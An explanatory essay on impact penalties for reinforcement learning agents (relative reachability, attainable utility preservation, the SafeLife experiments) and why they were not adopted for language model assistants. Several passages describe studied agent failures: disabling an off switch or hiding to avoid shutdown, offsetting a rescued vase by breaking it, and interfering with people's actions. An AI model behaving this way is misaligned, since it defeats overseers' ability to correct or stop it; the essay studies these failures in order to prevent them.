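# Why impact penalties designed for reinforcement learning agents were not carried over to language model assistants

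## What an impact penalty is and what it needs

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent's actions change its surroundings. It is meant to stop the agent from causing side effects, which are changes its task doesn't require. AI safety researchers worked on such penalties mainly between 2016 and 2021. They designed them for agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward.

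Since then, language models, which produce text, have become the best-known AI systems, and the developers who turned them into assistants did not adopt the penalties. The research may have become obsolete, or it may only have looked inapplicable. To tell which, we need a fairly exact idea of what an impact penalty consists of.

### The vase on the robot's path

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard illustration. A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The reward depends only on moving the box. Going around the vase takes longer than going through it, so a robot that maximises its reward will probably knock the vase over.

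The robot may understand its situation and correctly predict that it will break the vase. But a reward function gives a number to every outcome, and leaving the vase out of it has the same effect as giving the vase a value of zero. "Box delivered, vase broken" then gets the same number as "box delivered, vase whole", so the robot will break the vase to save even a little time.

A designer who subtracts reward for breaking the vase would also need penalties for shorting out the electrical socket, damaging the walls, and harming anything else in the room, even things nobody thought of. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) made the same point about much more powerful systems. Killing a patient also destroys the cancer cells, so the goal of curing the cancer needs a clause against killing. It then needs clauses against imprisoning people and making them unhappy,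 and the list has to grow with the system's power. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed defining low impact in general instead, so that a system would stay tolerable even with a badly written goal.

Amodei and colleagues wanted a general penalty because side effects are similar across tasks. Knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot is painting or cleaning, so a penalty that works for one job might carry over to the next. They also expected side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and a random change is more likely to spoil the arrangement than to improve it. The case for leaving things as they are depends heavily on that assumption, and it is much weaker in a room that somebody has just wrecked.

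Some tasks require irreversible changes, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Making an omelette, for example, requires breaking eggs. A rule that the agent must always be able to get back to the starting state would be simpler than a penalty, but it would forbid the omelette no matter how high the reward. Under a penalty, the agent can still break the eggs if the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

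### States, actions and doing nothing

The designers of these penalties wrote them for a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of acting in steps. An MDP consists of

- a set of states, for instance every possible arrangement of robot, box and vase in the room;
- a set of actions, such as moving one square up, down, left or right;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
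- a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 percent of its full value.

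The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the total discounted future reward an agent can expect after taking that action in that state. An agent that knows its Q-values for the best policy only has to pick the action with the highest Q-value. Q-values also measure what an agent can still achieve, and some impact penalties use them for that.

The last requirement is a no-op, an action that counts as doing nothing for one step. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, assume that the agent has one. A robot on a grid of squares easily meets this requirement by staying where it is.

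### The general form

Most of the proposals share one structure, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, wrote out roughly like this:

R(sₜ) = R_task(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here R_task is the reward that the designer specified, sₜ is the actual state at step t, and bₜ is the baseline, the state against which the designer measures change. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two into a number, and the penalty weight λ sets how much that number counts against the task. (Krakovna and colleagues write β for the weight, and Armstrong and Levinstein write μ.)

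Suppose the robot earns 50 for delivering the box and loses 1 for each step. The route through the vase takes 6 steps and the route around it takes 8, so the totals are 44 and 42, and the robot breaks the vase to gain 2 points. Now let d be 1 if the vase breaks and 0 otherwise, charged once. With λ at 5, the total for the direct route falls to 39, so the robot goes around. A cooking robot that earns 50 for an omelette and is charged the same 1 unit of deviation for breaking the eggs still gets 45, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so it cooks.

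The weight λ has to be in the right range, though. With λ at 1, the direct way scores higher again, 43 to 42. With λ at 60, making the omelette scores −10, so the cooking robot stands still. Any weight between 2 and 50 gives the behaviour the designer wanted in both cases, but the designer can find these limits only because the example is small enough to solve by hand.

Armstrong and Levinstein also capped the task reward but not the penalty, a safeguard that is not in the formula. Without the cap, a large enough gain on the task could outweigh the penalty for any amount of damage.

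### Five requirements

Lindner and colleagues discuss three design decisions for an impact penalty: the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight. The penalty also needs a description of the state and a process that acts on the final number, which are easy to overlook because reinforcement learning in an MDP already includes them. A designer who wants to use an impact penalty anywhere else has to supply all five.

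1. A description of the state. Nobody can measure a change without some record of what was there before and after. Amodei and colleagues mention a spinning fan, which is either a constant feature of the room or something that never stops changing, depending on how the designer represents it. Too much detail is a problem as well. Strictly speaking every action shifts particles everywhere, so Armstrong and Levinstein suggested comparing worlds only on coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. For a superintelligent system they thought it would take millions of these, if not billions.

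2. A baseline. The state at the start is the obvious choice, but an agent that pays for every departure from it has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. Later proposals mostly compare with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, in one version or another, and this is where the no-op comes in. Doing nothing can itself be dangerous. A robot that stops acting while it carries a heavy box is anything but passive, and Lindner and colleagues give the case of a car on a highway, where an agent that takes no action probably crashes.

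3. A computable deviation measure. The two that attracted the most work both look at what the agent could still do: relative reachability at how much harder each state has become to reach, attainable utility preservation (AUP) at how far the agent's Q-values have moved for a set of other rewards. A measure of sheer size can go badly wrong. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose agent pays for the mass of waste it releases. A kilogram of oxygen then costs as much as a kilogram of poison, and the agent may settle on a reaction with little waste, most of it toxic. Adjusting λ does not help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a lower one lets the poison out. So the designer has to put some judgement of good and bad back in, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

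4. A penalty weight. In practice designers often start with a high λ and reduce it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a search in fixed steps can jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage, and Armstrong and Levinstein had already noted that the useful range may be very small. Turner and colleagues read λ, loosely, as the designer's belief about how far the task reward might be wrong. That is a sensible reading, but it does not tell anyone what value to choose.

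5. A training or selection process that uses the penalised score. Subtracting λ · d on paper changes nothing about what an agent does. Turner and colleagues put the score to use in both of the available ways. One of their agents learned by trial and error from the penalised reward, while others planned several steps ahead with a perfect model of their surroundings and chose the actions with the best penalised total. Without one or the other, the penalty is only a measurement of the damage.

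### From robots to language models

Barnett (2019), in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, reports that very little published work on impact penalties appeared in the first five years after Stuart Armstrong posted his first suggestions. A survey of that early literature found four papers, including the original article. Work then picked up. Amodei and colleagues listed side effects among five research problems in 2016, and the paper by Armstrong and Levinstein, with 2015 on its title page, appeared in 2017. Relative reachability followed in 2018 and AUP in 2019. In January 2021, Lindner and colleagues reviewed the unsolved difficulties but still thought the idea promising. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reviewed the proposals again and suggested new directions, but by then most of the attention had moved to a different kind of system.

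A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns probabilities to possible continuations. It learns to do this in pretraining, when a developer trains it on an enormous collection of text to predict each next word or fragment of a word. Pretraining does not involve acting in an environment. If a user types a question into a model that has only been pretrained, the model may continue the text with another question.

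Training from human feedback turns a language model into an assistant that answers users. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers started from the pretrained model GPT-3 and collected people's judgments of which of several outputs was better. They then used these preferences as the reward signal for reinforcement learning. The resulting InstructGPT models had the same architecture as GPT-3, but raters found their answers more appropriate and more faithful to explicit instructions. Reinforcement learning therefore remained in use when the field moved to language models, and a designer could in principle still subtract a penalty from the reward.

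A chat assistant is a pretrained language model with further training to answer users, and text is its only output. If a user asks how to get the box across the room, it can describe a route, which the user may or may not take. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that systems that only give recommendations to people typically have limited potential for harm, whereas systems in direct control of, say, an industrial process can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct. Bad advice can still lead to a broken vase, but only if someone follows it, and the developer has no table of transition probabilities for what that person will do with the text.

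A language model agent also calls tools. The model writes a command for a shell (the text interface through which a user operates a computer) or a query for a database, a surrounding program executes it, and the result goes back into the model's input for the next step. This lets the system change things directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines AI agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight, and describes them as increasingly capable and reliable but still prone to basic errors. Their side effects are ordinary. Alongside the robot and its vase, Krakovna and colleagues mentioned an agent that should remove a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily.

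That example fits a language model agent with a shell rather well, which makes it harder to tell why impact penalties were not carried over. They may have fallen out of use because training from human feedback already teaches a model to leave the vase alone, in which case the research is obsolete and the file example needs no formula. Another possible reason is that a chat assistant has no usable state, no-op or deviation measure, and that obstacle may shrink once the model gets tools. Whether a penalty is useful for such an agent depends on how many of the five requirements the agent can meet, and on whether the penalty would prevent any damage that ordinary training does not.

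## Relative reachability in grid worlds

Relative reachability meets all five requirements, though only in very small worlds. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed it in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (2018). In 2019 they rewrote much of the paper and retitled it *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*.

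Relative reachability measures damage by the options an agent loses. Once an agent has broken a vase beyond repair, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. A designer can count those lost states without defining a vase or knowing what anyone wanted it for.

### Three baselines

The count is made against a baseline. The simplest is the starting-state baseline, which penalizes the agent for each state it could have reached at the beginning and can't reach now. This works as long as only the agent causes changes.

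Krakovna and colleagues built the Sushi world, a simulated grid with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a human, who eats it. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which has nothing to do with the sushi. But when the human eats the sushi, every state with sushi in it becomes unreachable, and the agent receives the same penalty as if it had destroyed the dish itself. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, meaning that the penalty gives the agent a reason to stop changes that people make.

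The inaction baseline removes that incentive by setting bₜ to the state the world would be in at step t if the agent had done nothing since the start. The human would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent receives no penalty for the loss.

The inaction baseline causes a problem when the task is to prevent something. In the Vase world, a vase on the belt will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, rescuing it counts as a deviation from the baseline. States with a broken vase are now a few steps further away than they would have been, and the agent is penalized for this. So the agent collects the points, then puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break, which returns the world to the baseline and ends the penalty. This is called offsetting, in which an agent undoes the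 effect of its own earlier action.

The 2018 version of the paper works this out in a toy model. After the rescue, the agent receives a penalty of λ(1 − γ), or 0.3 with λ at 30 and γ at 0.99, at every step until the episode (one run of the task) ends. With T steps left, it leaves the vase alone only if the movement penalty for putting it back would exceed Tλ(1 − γ). Movement isn't penalized in the Vase world, so even a tiny penalty after the rescue makes the agent put the vase back and break it.

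The 2019 revision added the stepwise inaction baseline, in which bₜ is the state that would have followed if the agent had acted as it did up to step t − 1 and then taken a single no-op. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off the belt, so the agent does not avoid any penalty by putting it back.

However, a comparison that starts afresh at every step can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase reaches the ground, it would break whether the agent moved or stood still during that last step, so the agent receives no penalty for the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore combined the stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts, which simulate the agent doing nothing from a given state onwards. One rollout starts just after the drop, and another starts from the state in which the agent held on to the vase. The vase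 breaks only in the first, so comparing the two penalizes the agent when it lets go.

### Reachability and relative reachability

Reachability is a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of states x and y:

reach(x, y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps a policy takes to get from x to y, and E is the average over chance events. In the discounted version, with γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. In the undiscounted version, reachability is the probability of ever getting to y, which is always 1 or 0 if the world contains no chance events.

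The simplest deviation measure built on this is unreachability:

d(sₜ, bₜ) = 1 − reach(sₜ, bₜ)

It measures how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline state and ignores every other state. Relative reachability covers them all:

d(sₜ, bₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(reach(bₜ, s) − reach(sₜ, s), 0)

For each state s, the formula takes the amount by which s is harder to reach from the actual state than from the baseline. It counts gains as zero and averages the result over all |S| states. (AUP generalises this by putting any reward function in the place of "reach state s".)

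Suppose a room has four positions for the agent and two vases that nobody can repair. Each vase is either whole or broken, so the room has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. At the start the agent can reach all 16, since it can walk anywhere and break either vase. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the 8 states in which that vase is whole. If it breaks the other as well, it can reach only 4 states, one for each position. Without discounting, and with the starting state as the baseline, the measures have the following values.

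| Vases broken | States still reachable | Relative reachability | Unreachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 8 | 8/16 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 4 | 12/16 = 0.75 | 1 |

The unreachability penalty reaches its maximum when the agent breaks one vase, so the agent then has no reason to spare the other. The same happens whenever a task requires an irreversible action. Once a cook has broken an egg, setting fire to the kitchen would not increase the penalty.

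Krakovna and colleagues objected that measures like unreachability penalise one broken vase as heavily as a hundred. Relative reachability improves on this, but perhaps by less than one would hope. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so the penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.875 for three, approaching 1. The penalty for a hundred broken vases is only about twice the penalty for one, and breaking a tenth vase after nine others adds only about 0.001. The penalty still grows with each vase, which is all that Krakovna and colleagues required of it. They suggested weighting the states in future work, which could change these proportions, but someone would then have to decide which states matter.

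### What failed and what passed

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties on a tabular Q-learning agent, which keeps a table with a Q-value for every action in every state and updates it from experience. The agent trained for 10,000 episodes. The share of random exploratory moves fell steadily to zero over the first 9,000 episodes and stayed there for the rest.

Besides Sushi and Vase, the experiments used the Box world, in which a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner, and nobody can get it out. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still move it afterwards. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move.

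They combined each of the three baselines with three deviation measures: unreachability, relative reachability and the attainable utility measure from AUP. They also varied the discounting and the treatment of gains. A truncated measure penalizes only losses, as in the formula above, while an absolute measure also penalizes new options. They tested 24 penalties in each world, after excluding combinations that made no sense or did not converge. The table lists the worlds in which each kind of penalty led to the bad behaviour.

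| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Box | Box; also Vase if discounted | Box |
| Relative reachability | Sushi | Vase, unless undiscounted and truncated | none |
| Attainable utility | Sushi | Vase (the truncated version only some of the time) | none |

Unreachability fails in the Box world with every baseline. Whichever way the agent pushes the box, the agent ends up on the other side of it and can't restore the earlier arrangement, so both paths incur the full penalty and the agent takes the shorter one. Unreachability succeeds in the Sushi world with the starting-state baseline only because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is constant and can't influence its behavior. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the results for DeepMind's safety research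 blog, says this success is "arguably, for the wrong reason".

The exception in the Vase world is easier to justify under the inaction baseline. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so an undiscounted measure that ignores gains in reachability does not penalize it, and the agent has nothing to offset.

These are good results for relative reachability, but they cover less than the number of combinations suggests. On a scale where 1 is the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 is the bad behaviour, an agent without a penalty already scored 0.8 in the Sushi world and 0.98 in the Vase world. Those two worlds mainly show whether a penalty creates a new problem. Only the Box world shows a penalty preventing damage the agent would otherwise do.

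The way λ was chosen also makes the results look better. For each penalty in each world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of λ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. They measured performance with a separate function, hidden from the agent, that represents the designer's true preferences. The experiments therefore show that a suitable value exists, but they don't show that a designer could find it without such a function, and a designer who had one for the real world would hardly need the penalty.

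Relative reachability with the inaction baseline, undiscounted and truncated, passed in all three worlds but failed in a fourth, where the agent disabled an off switch that would otherwise have ended the episode before it reached the goal. Disabling the switch presumably lets the agent reach more states, and the truncated measure does not penalize such gains. With the absolute version, the agent left the switch alone, but that version had led to offsetting in the Vase world, and it also penalizes changes that improve things. Krakovna and colleagues had no results of their own for the stepwise baseline in the fourth world.

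### The open door

The stepwise baseline performed best overall in the three main worlds. A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) recommended against it.

The stepwise baseline gives an agent no incentive to offset the effects of its earlier actions, whether the offsetting is good or bad. Suppose an agent has to go to the store and must open the door to leave the house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The owner of the house would want the agent to offset this effect by closing the door. An inaction rollout, which simulates the agent doing nothing after it opens the door, predicts the broken vase, so the agent receives a penalty for opening the door. But it receives this penalty whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the baseline already includes the broken vase,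 so the agent has no further reason to prevent it.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore went back to the baseline of inaction from the start, in which the door is shut and the vase is whole. This baseline brings back the problem of the Vase world, which they now wanted to solve through the task reward. If the designer rewards the agent for every step at which the vase is intact, rather than once for taking it off the belt, the agent no longer gains by putting it back.

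Victoria Krakovna told the podcast AXRP (2021) that she had become less keen on the Vase world as a test because its reward was badly designed. In an early version, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back, collecting the reward each time. The host, Daniel Filan, doubted that a better reward function would be feasible for larger tasks. If an AI system finds a cure for cancer, the patients who live longer are a departure from the inaction baseline, and the designer would have to write such good consequences into the reward. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and had no good answer. Impact penalties were supposed to save the designer from listing every possible harm, so having to list every benefit is a serious drawback.

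She saw another difficulty with the inaction baseline, which compares the current world with one in which the agent never did anything. That comparison becomes less relevant the longer the agent runs. One could reset the baseline whenever the agent finishes a subtask, but she called that ad hoc as well.

The 2020 paper gave the measure a better theoretical footing. It argues that side effects matter because someone may later want to do something else in the same place, so the agent should be rewarded for keeping future tasks achievable. If each future task is to reach some state, and the agent gets no extra credit for tasks that would have become impossible anyway, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability in a world without chance events.

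The paper also defines a penalty as causing interference if, with the task reward set to zero, some other policy scores better than the baseline policy. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their method avoids this in worlds without chance events. In worlds with chance events, it is harder even to say what the agent should do. If there's a 10 percent chance that a person will walk in and knock over a vase, the agent should let it happen in those cases and still not break the vase in the other 90 percent. To do this, it would have to know which case it is in. A simulator makes this possible by replaying the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues did not see how to do it outside a simulator.

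### What made the computation possible

For relative reachability, the agent needed a second table, which stored how reachable each state was from every other. All entries started at 0, except those for a state's reachability from itself. Each time the agent moved, the program updated every pair of states that the new step connected. This method assumes that an action always has the same result. It also needs a lot of memory. The 16 states of the two-vase example make 256 pairs, but a room with 30 objects, each either whole or broken, has about a billion states, even without counting the objects' positions, and more than a billion billion pairs.

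Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the exact measure is not tractable in anything more complex than a grid world, and proposed using a set of representative states. The 2020 experiments included a puzzle where the agent collects coins and can get boxes stuck on the way. The exact version of the future-task method could handle two boxes and two coins, but ran out of memory with three of each. A small neural network that estimated the values did run on the larger puzzle, and left 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without a penalty. The network was less reliable than the exact method in the Box world, where it averaged 0.22 side effects and the exact method caused none.

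The table also requires a list of states at the right level of detail. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said she wanted the description to be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference people care about. She hoped that a household robot would learn suitable features from training on ordinary tasks and that designers could then define the penalty over those features, but she had not tried this.

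To compute the baseline, the 2019 experiments used a simulator with a perfect model of the environment, which supplied the outcome of every no-op. In 2020 the agent instead estimated the effects of no-ops from its own experience and got similar results, so a perfect model was not strictly necessary, at least on small grids.

The no-op itself is harder to replace. In a grid world, staying put is practically the same as being switched off. "How to define inaction outside toy environments?" is the first open question on the slides of a talk by Krakovna (2019). Where a no-op is dangerous, the penalty can also miss smaller damage. In the 2019 paper's example, an agent driving a car on a winding road isn't penalized for spilling coffee, because the crash that follows a no-op would have spilled it anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but it only makes sense for driving,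 and Krakovna and colleagues wanted a definition that didn't depend on the task.

Another question on the Krakovna slides is whether measuring side effects is useful, or whether an agent can simply learn to avoid them from human feedback. In their 2019 paper, Krakovna and colleagues expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable than feedback alone. How well feedback works depends on how varied the situations are in which people give it and how well the agent generalises from them, and both are hard to quantify. They thought the penalty might be combined with feedback, so that people would have to give less of it. They did not test the penalty against feedback.

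## Attainable utility preservation, from small grids to the SafeLife game

Krakovna and colleagues could not compute relative reachability exactly outside small grids, because the method stores a number for every pair of states. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) stores much less. The designer chooses some auxiliary reward functions, which the agent never has to pursue, and the agent learns Q-values for each of them. The penalty for an action depends on how much it changes those Q-values. By 2020 researchers had used this method to test an impact penalty in a game with billions of states.

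### Impact on goals instead of on the world

Alexander Turner, who devised AUP, first tried to penalise an agent's effects on the world, but faced a dilemma. If the penalty covers every effect, the agent has a reason to stop other people from causing any, as in the Sushi world. If it exempts effects that other people cause, the agent has a reason to get them to do the damage. In 2018 Turner concluded that he had been measuring the wrong thing. He now held that an event has a large impact if it changes how well someone can achieve their goals.

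One of his examples shows how the two views differ. One action rotates a distant shell of the universe, which nobody can ever reach, by 180 degrees. Another ruins the Earth but leaves the agent what it needs to survive. Relative reachability treats the rotation as the greatest possible impact because it puts every earlier state of the universe out of reach. But nobody could have used that shell, so people can still do almost everything they could before, whereas they can do very little after the Earth is ruined.

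Ideally, the penalty would track what people can achieve. That is hard to compute, so AUP uses the agent's own abilities as a stand-in.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) bases its case on the way designers write a reward function, watch what the agent does, and then correct the function. They can correct a factory robot that drives to the wrong place, but if it breaks expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. Nobody knows the correct reward function in advance, but damage that gets in the way of one goal usually gets in the way of many. Spilled paint, for instance, interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. So an agent that stays able to pursue a range of arbitrary rewards will probably stay able to pursue the correct one.

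### The formula

AUP compares each action a with the no-op, written ∅, taken from the same state s:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the task reward and Qᵢ is the Q-value for the i-th auxiliary reward. The comparison restarts at every step, so it uses the stepwise inaction baseline from the previous section.

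Suppose a robot stands in front of a vase, with a window just behind it. The robot can walk through the vase or do nothing. It has three auxiliary rewards, each of which gives 1 for every step when some condition holds, and γ is 0.9.

| Condition | Q-value after the no-op | Q-value after breaking the vase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vase is whole | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| The robot is at the window | 7.29 | 8.1 | 0.81 |
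| There are shards on the floor | 8.1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 25.39 | | 10.71 |

The penalty before weighting is 10.71 / 25.39, or about 0.42. Most of it comes from the vase, which the robot can't restore. The other two values change only because the robot reaches the window, or a floor with shards on it, one step sooner than if it had waited.

PENALTY is divided by SCALE because the size of an auxiliary reward is arbitrary. If a designer multiplies all three rewards by 1,000, the best way to pursue each one stays the same, but PENALTY becomes 1,000 times larger. Dividing by SCALE cancels this increase. The version of SCALE above requires positive rewards. A designer can instead divide by the penalty for some mild action.

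Dividing PENALTY by SCALE also makes λ easier to interpret. In most of the 2019 grid worlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal. It can't earn auxiliary reward after that, so its auxiliary Q-values fall to zero and PENALTY equals SCALE. The agent therefore receives 1 − λ for reaching a goal worth 1, and with λ above 1 it never finishes the task.

The usual form of relative reachability counts only losses, while AUP also counts gains. Turner and colleagues used the example of an off switch to explain why gains should count, even though getting better at doing the right thing seems harmless. Suppose the agent predicts that people will switch it off if it does nothing. It can't earn any reward once it is off, so hiding in the factory instead raises all its auxiliary Q-values relative to the no-op. A penalty on losses alone would allow this, and the designers would then be unable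 to correct the agent. Because AUP also counts losses, an agent that would otherwise have stayed on has no reason to switch itself off.

Turner's more general argument, from 2018, was that an action can use up resources, which leaves less for other goals, or acquire resources that help with almost any goal. An agent that takes control of more and more machinery loses no options, so the penalty has to count gains as well as losses to restrain that agent.

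### Random rewards in five small grids

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, each with one possible side effect:

- In Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck.
- In Damage, it can bump into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- In Correction, it can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps.
- In Offset, it can rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back.
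- In Interference, it can block a pallet on its way to a person.

The agent earned 1 for completing the task. A separate score, hidden from the agent, deducted 2 for the side effect.

Each trial used 30 auxiliary reward functions. Each function assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1, so none contained information about crates or people. The agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes to learn the Q-values, then trained for another 2,000 in which a fifth of its moves were random.

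Turner and colleagues also changed one part of AUP at a time. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model and used inaction rollouts. The agent without foresight learned by trial and error and compared each action with a single no-op.

| Agent | Worlds where it failed |
|---|---|
| AUP with planning | none |
| AUP without foresight | Correction |
| AUP that counts only losses | Correction |
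| AUP with the starting-state baseline | Correction, Interference |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | Offset |
| Relative reachability (losses only, inaction baseline) | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

Without foresight, the penalty is too small because it compares disabling the off switch now with waiting only one step. Suppose the agent receives an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step it is on. If it disables the switch now, it can collect this reward forever, which is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with γ at 0.996. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so the value is 249. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, although the agent has avoided a shutdown that would have deprived it of nearly all this reward. A planning agent simulates several no-ops in a row, so its penalty reflects the full difference.

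The most surprising result is that random rewards worked. In Options, five were enough to protect the crate. If the Q-values for different rewards were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of reward functions before one happened to protect it. Turner and colleagues took this result as support for their idea that damage to one goal is usually damage to many.

The comparison with relative reachability is less informative because Turner and colleagues expected that method to pass all five worlds too if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. Most of the advantage in the table therefore comes from those two choices rather than from replacing states with rewards, which mainly saves computation.

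### SafeLife

The grids had a few dozen states each, and an action taken in a given state always had the same result. Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test, a game called SafeLife. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they wrote that relative reachability and AUP both needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried to apply AUP to such environments in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020).

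SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead and changes according to how many of its neighbours are alive. Small differences can grow into very different patterns. In SafeLife an agent moves around the grid, and cells next to it neither come alive nor die, so it can ruin a moving pattern by walking up to it. At each step the agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells and can move, do nothing, or create or destroy a live cell beside it.

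In three of the four tasks, the agent earned reward for keeping grey cells alive in marked areas. The basic version was append-still-easy. Append-still had more green cells in the way, and append-spawn had devices that produced yellow cells at random. In the fourth task, prune-still-easy, the agent earned reward for removing red cells.

The reward did not depend on the green cells, and damage to them counted as the side effect. To score this damage, the researchers measured how far the arrangement of green cells at the end of an episode was from the arrangement that would have resulted without the agent. The agent did not receive this score, which was 0 if it left the green cells alone and rose by about 4 for each pattern it disturbed.

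#### One number as the auxiliary reward

A random number for every state is useless when there are billions of states, because the agent would practically never see the same state twice and could not learn the Q-values. Turner and colleagues therefore let a neural network produce the auxiliary reward. Training had three stages:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used the images from these steps to train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each image and a decoder tries to reconstruct it. The encoder had to compress each image into a single number, and that number became the auxiliary reward.
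2. For the next million steps, another network learned the Q-values for this reward. The researchers then froze it.
3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, while λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nobody chose what the number would represent, or told the agent anything about green cells. The formula was simpler than in 2019, because it averaged the changes over the auxiliary rewards and did not divide by SCALE. The values of λ in the two papers are therefore not comparable. λ rose gradually because an agent that faces a high penalty from the start may stand still before it has learned the task.

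The researchers compared AUP with four other agents. Two had no penalty; one trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the same reinforcement learning algorithm as AUP, and the other with an older algorithm, DQN. A third, "naive" agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The last agent used AUP with a random combination of pixel values in place of the encoder. For each task, the agents generally trained on four sets of eight random levels, with several runs per set, and the researchers tested them on the same levels.

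#### Results

The table compares AUP at the end of training with PPO without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 28% | higher |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | about the same |
| append-still | 63% | lower |
| append-spawn | 39% | 11% higher |

AUP reduced side effects in every task, and by more than half in two of them. In append-still, the reduction came with a lower reward and much longer episodes, about 780 steps compared with 472.

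The naive agent, which is penalized for any change from the starting state, did better than AUP on side effects in prune-still-easy and append-still, and about the same in append-still-easy. Very little changes in these tasks unless the agent changes it, so penalizing any change is almost the same as penalizing the side-effect score itself. But the naive agent earned less reward than AUP in all three tasks, and it usually earned none in append-spawn, where cells keep appearing by themselves.

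The naive agent also receives a penalty whenever it moves a crate, whereas AUP gives only a small penalty for changes the agent can undo. Turner and colleagues proved that if the agent can get from one state to another and back within k steps, the best achievable value of any reward between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.97, as in SafeLife, a change that takes five steps to undo can change a value by at most about 4.7 out of a possible 33.

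The 28 percent figure for append-still-easy probably understates AUP's side effects. When the researchers later varied AUP's settings on that task, they also ran the default settings on newly generated levels. There, AUP caused just over half the side effects that PPO did and earned 98 percent of PPO's reward. Their data suggest that the results depend heavily on which levels the generator produces.

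The same experiments showed where AUP began to fail. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, although even the worst version of AUP caused fewer than PPO. Reward also fell as levels were added, perhaps because the encoder's single number couldn't describe so many of them. An encoder that used 16 numbers did well even when every episode took place on a new level. Adding auxiliary rewards hurt performance, which was poor with four and eight, although adding them had helped in the 2019 grids.

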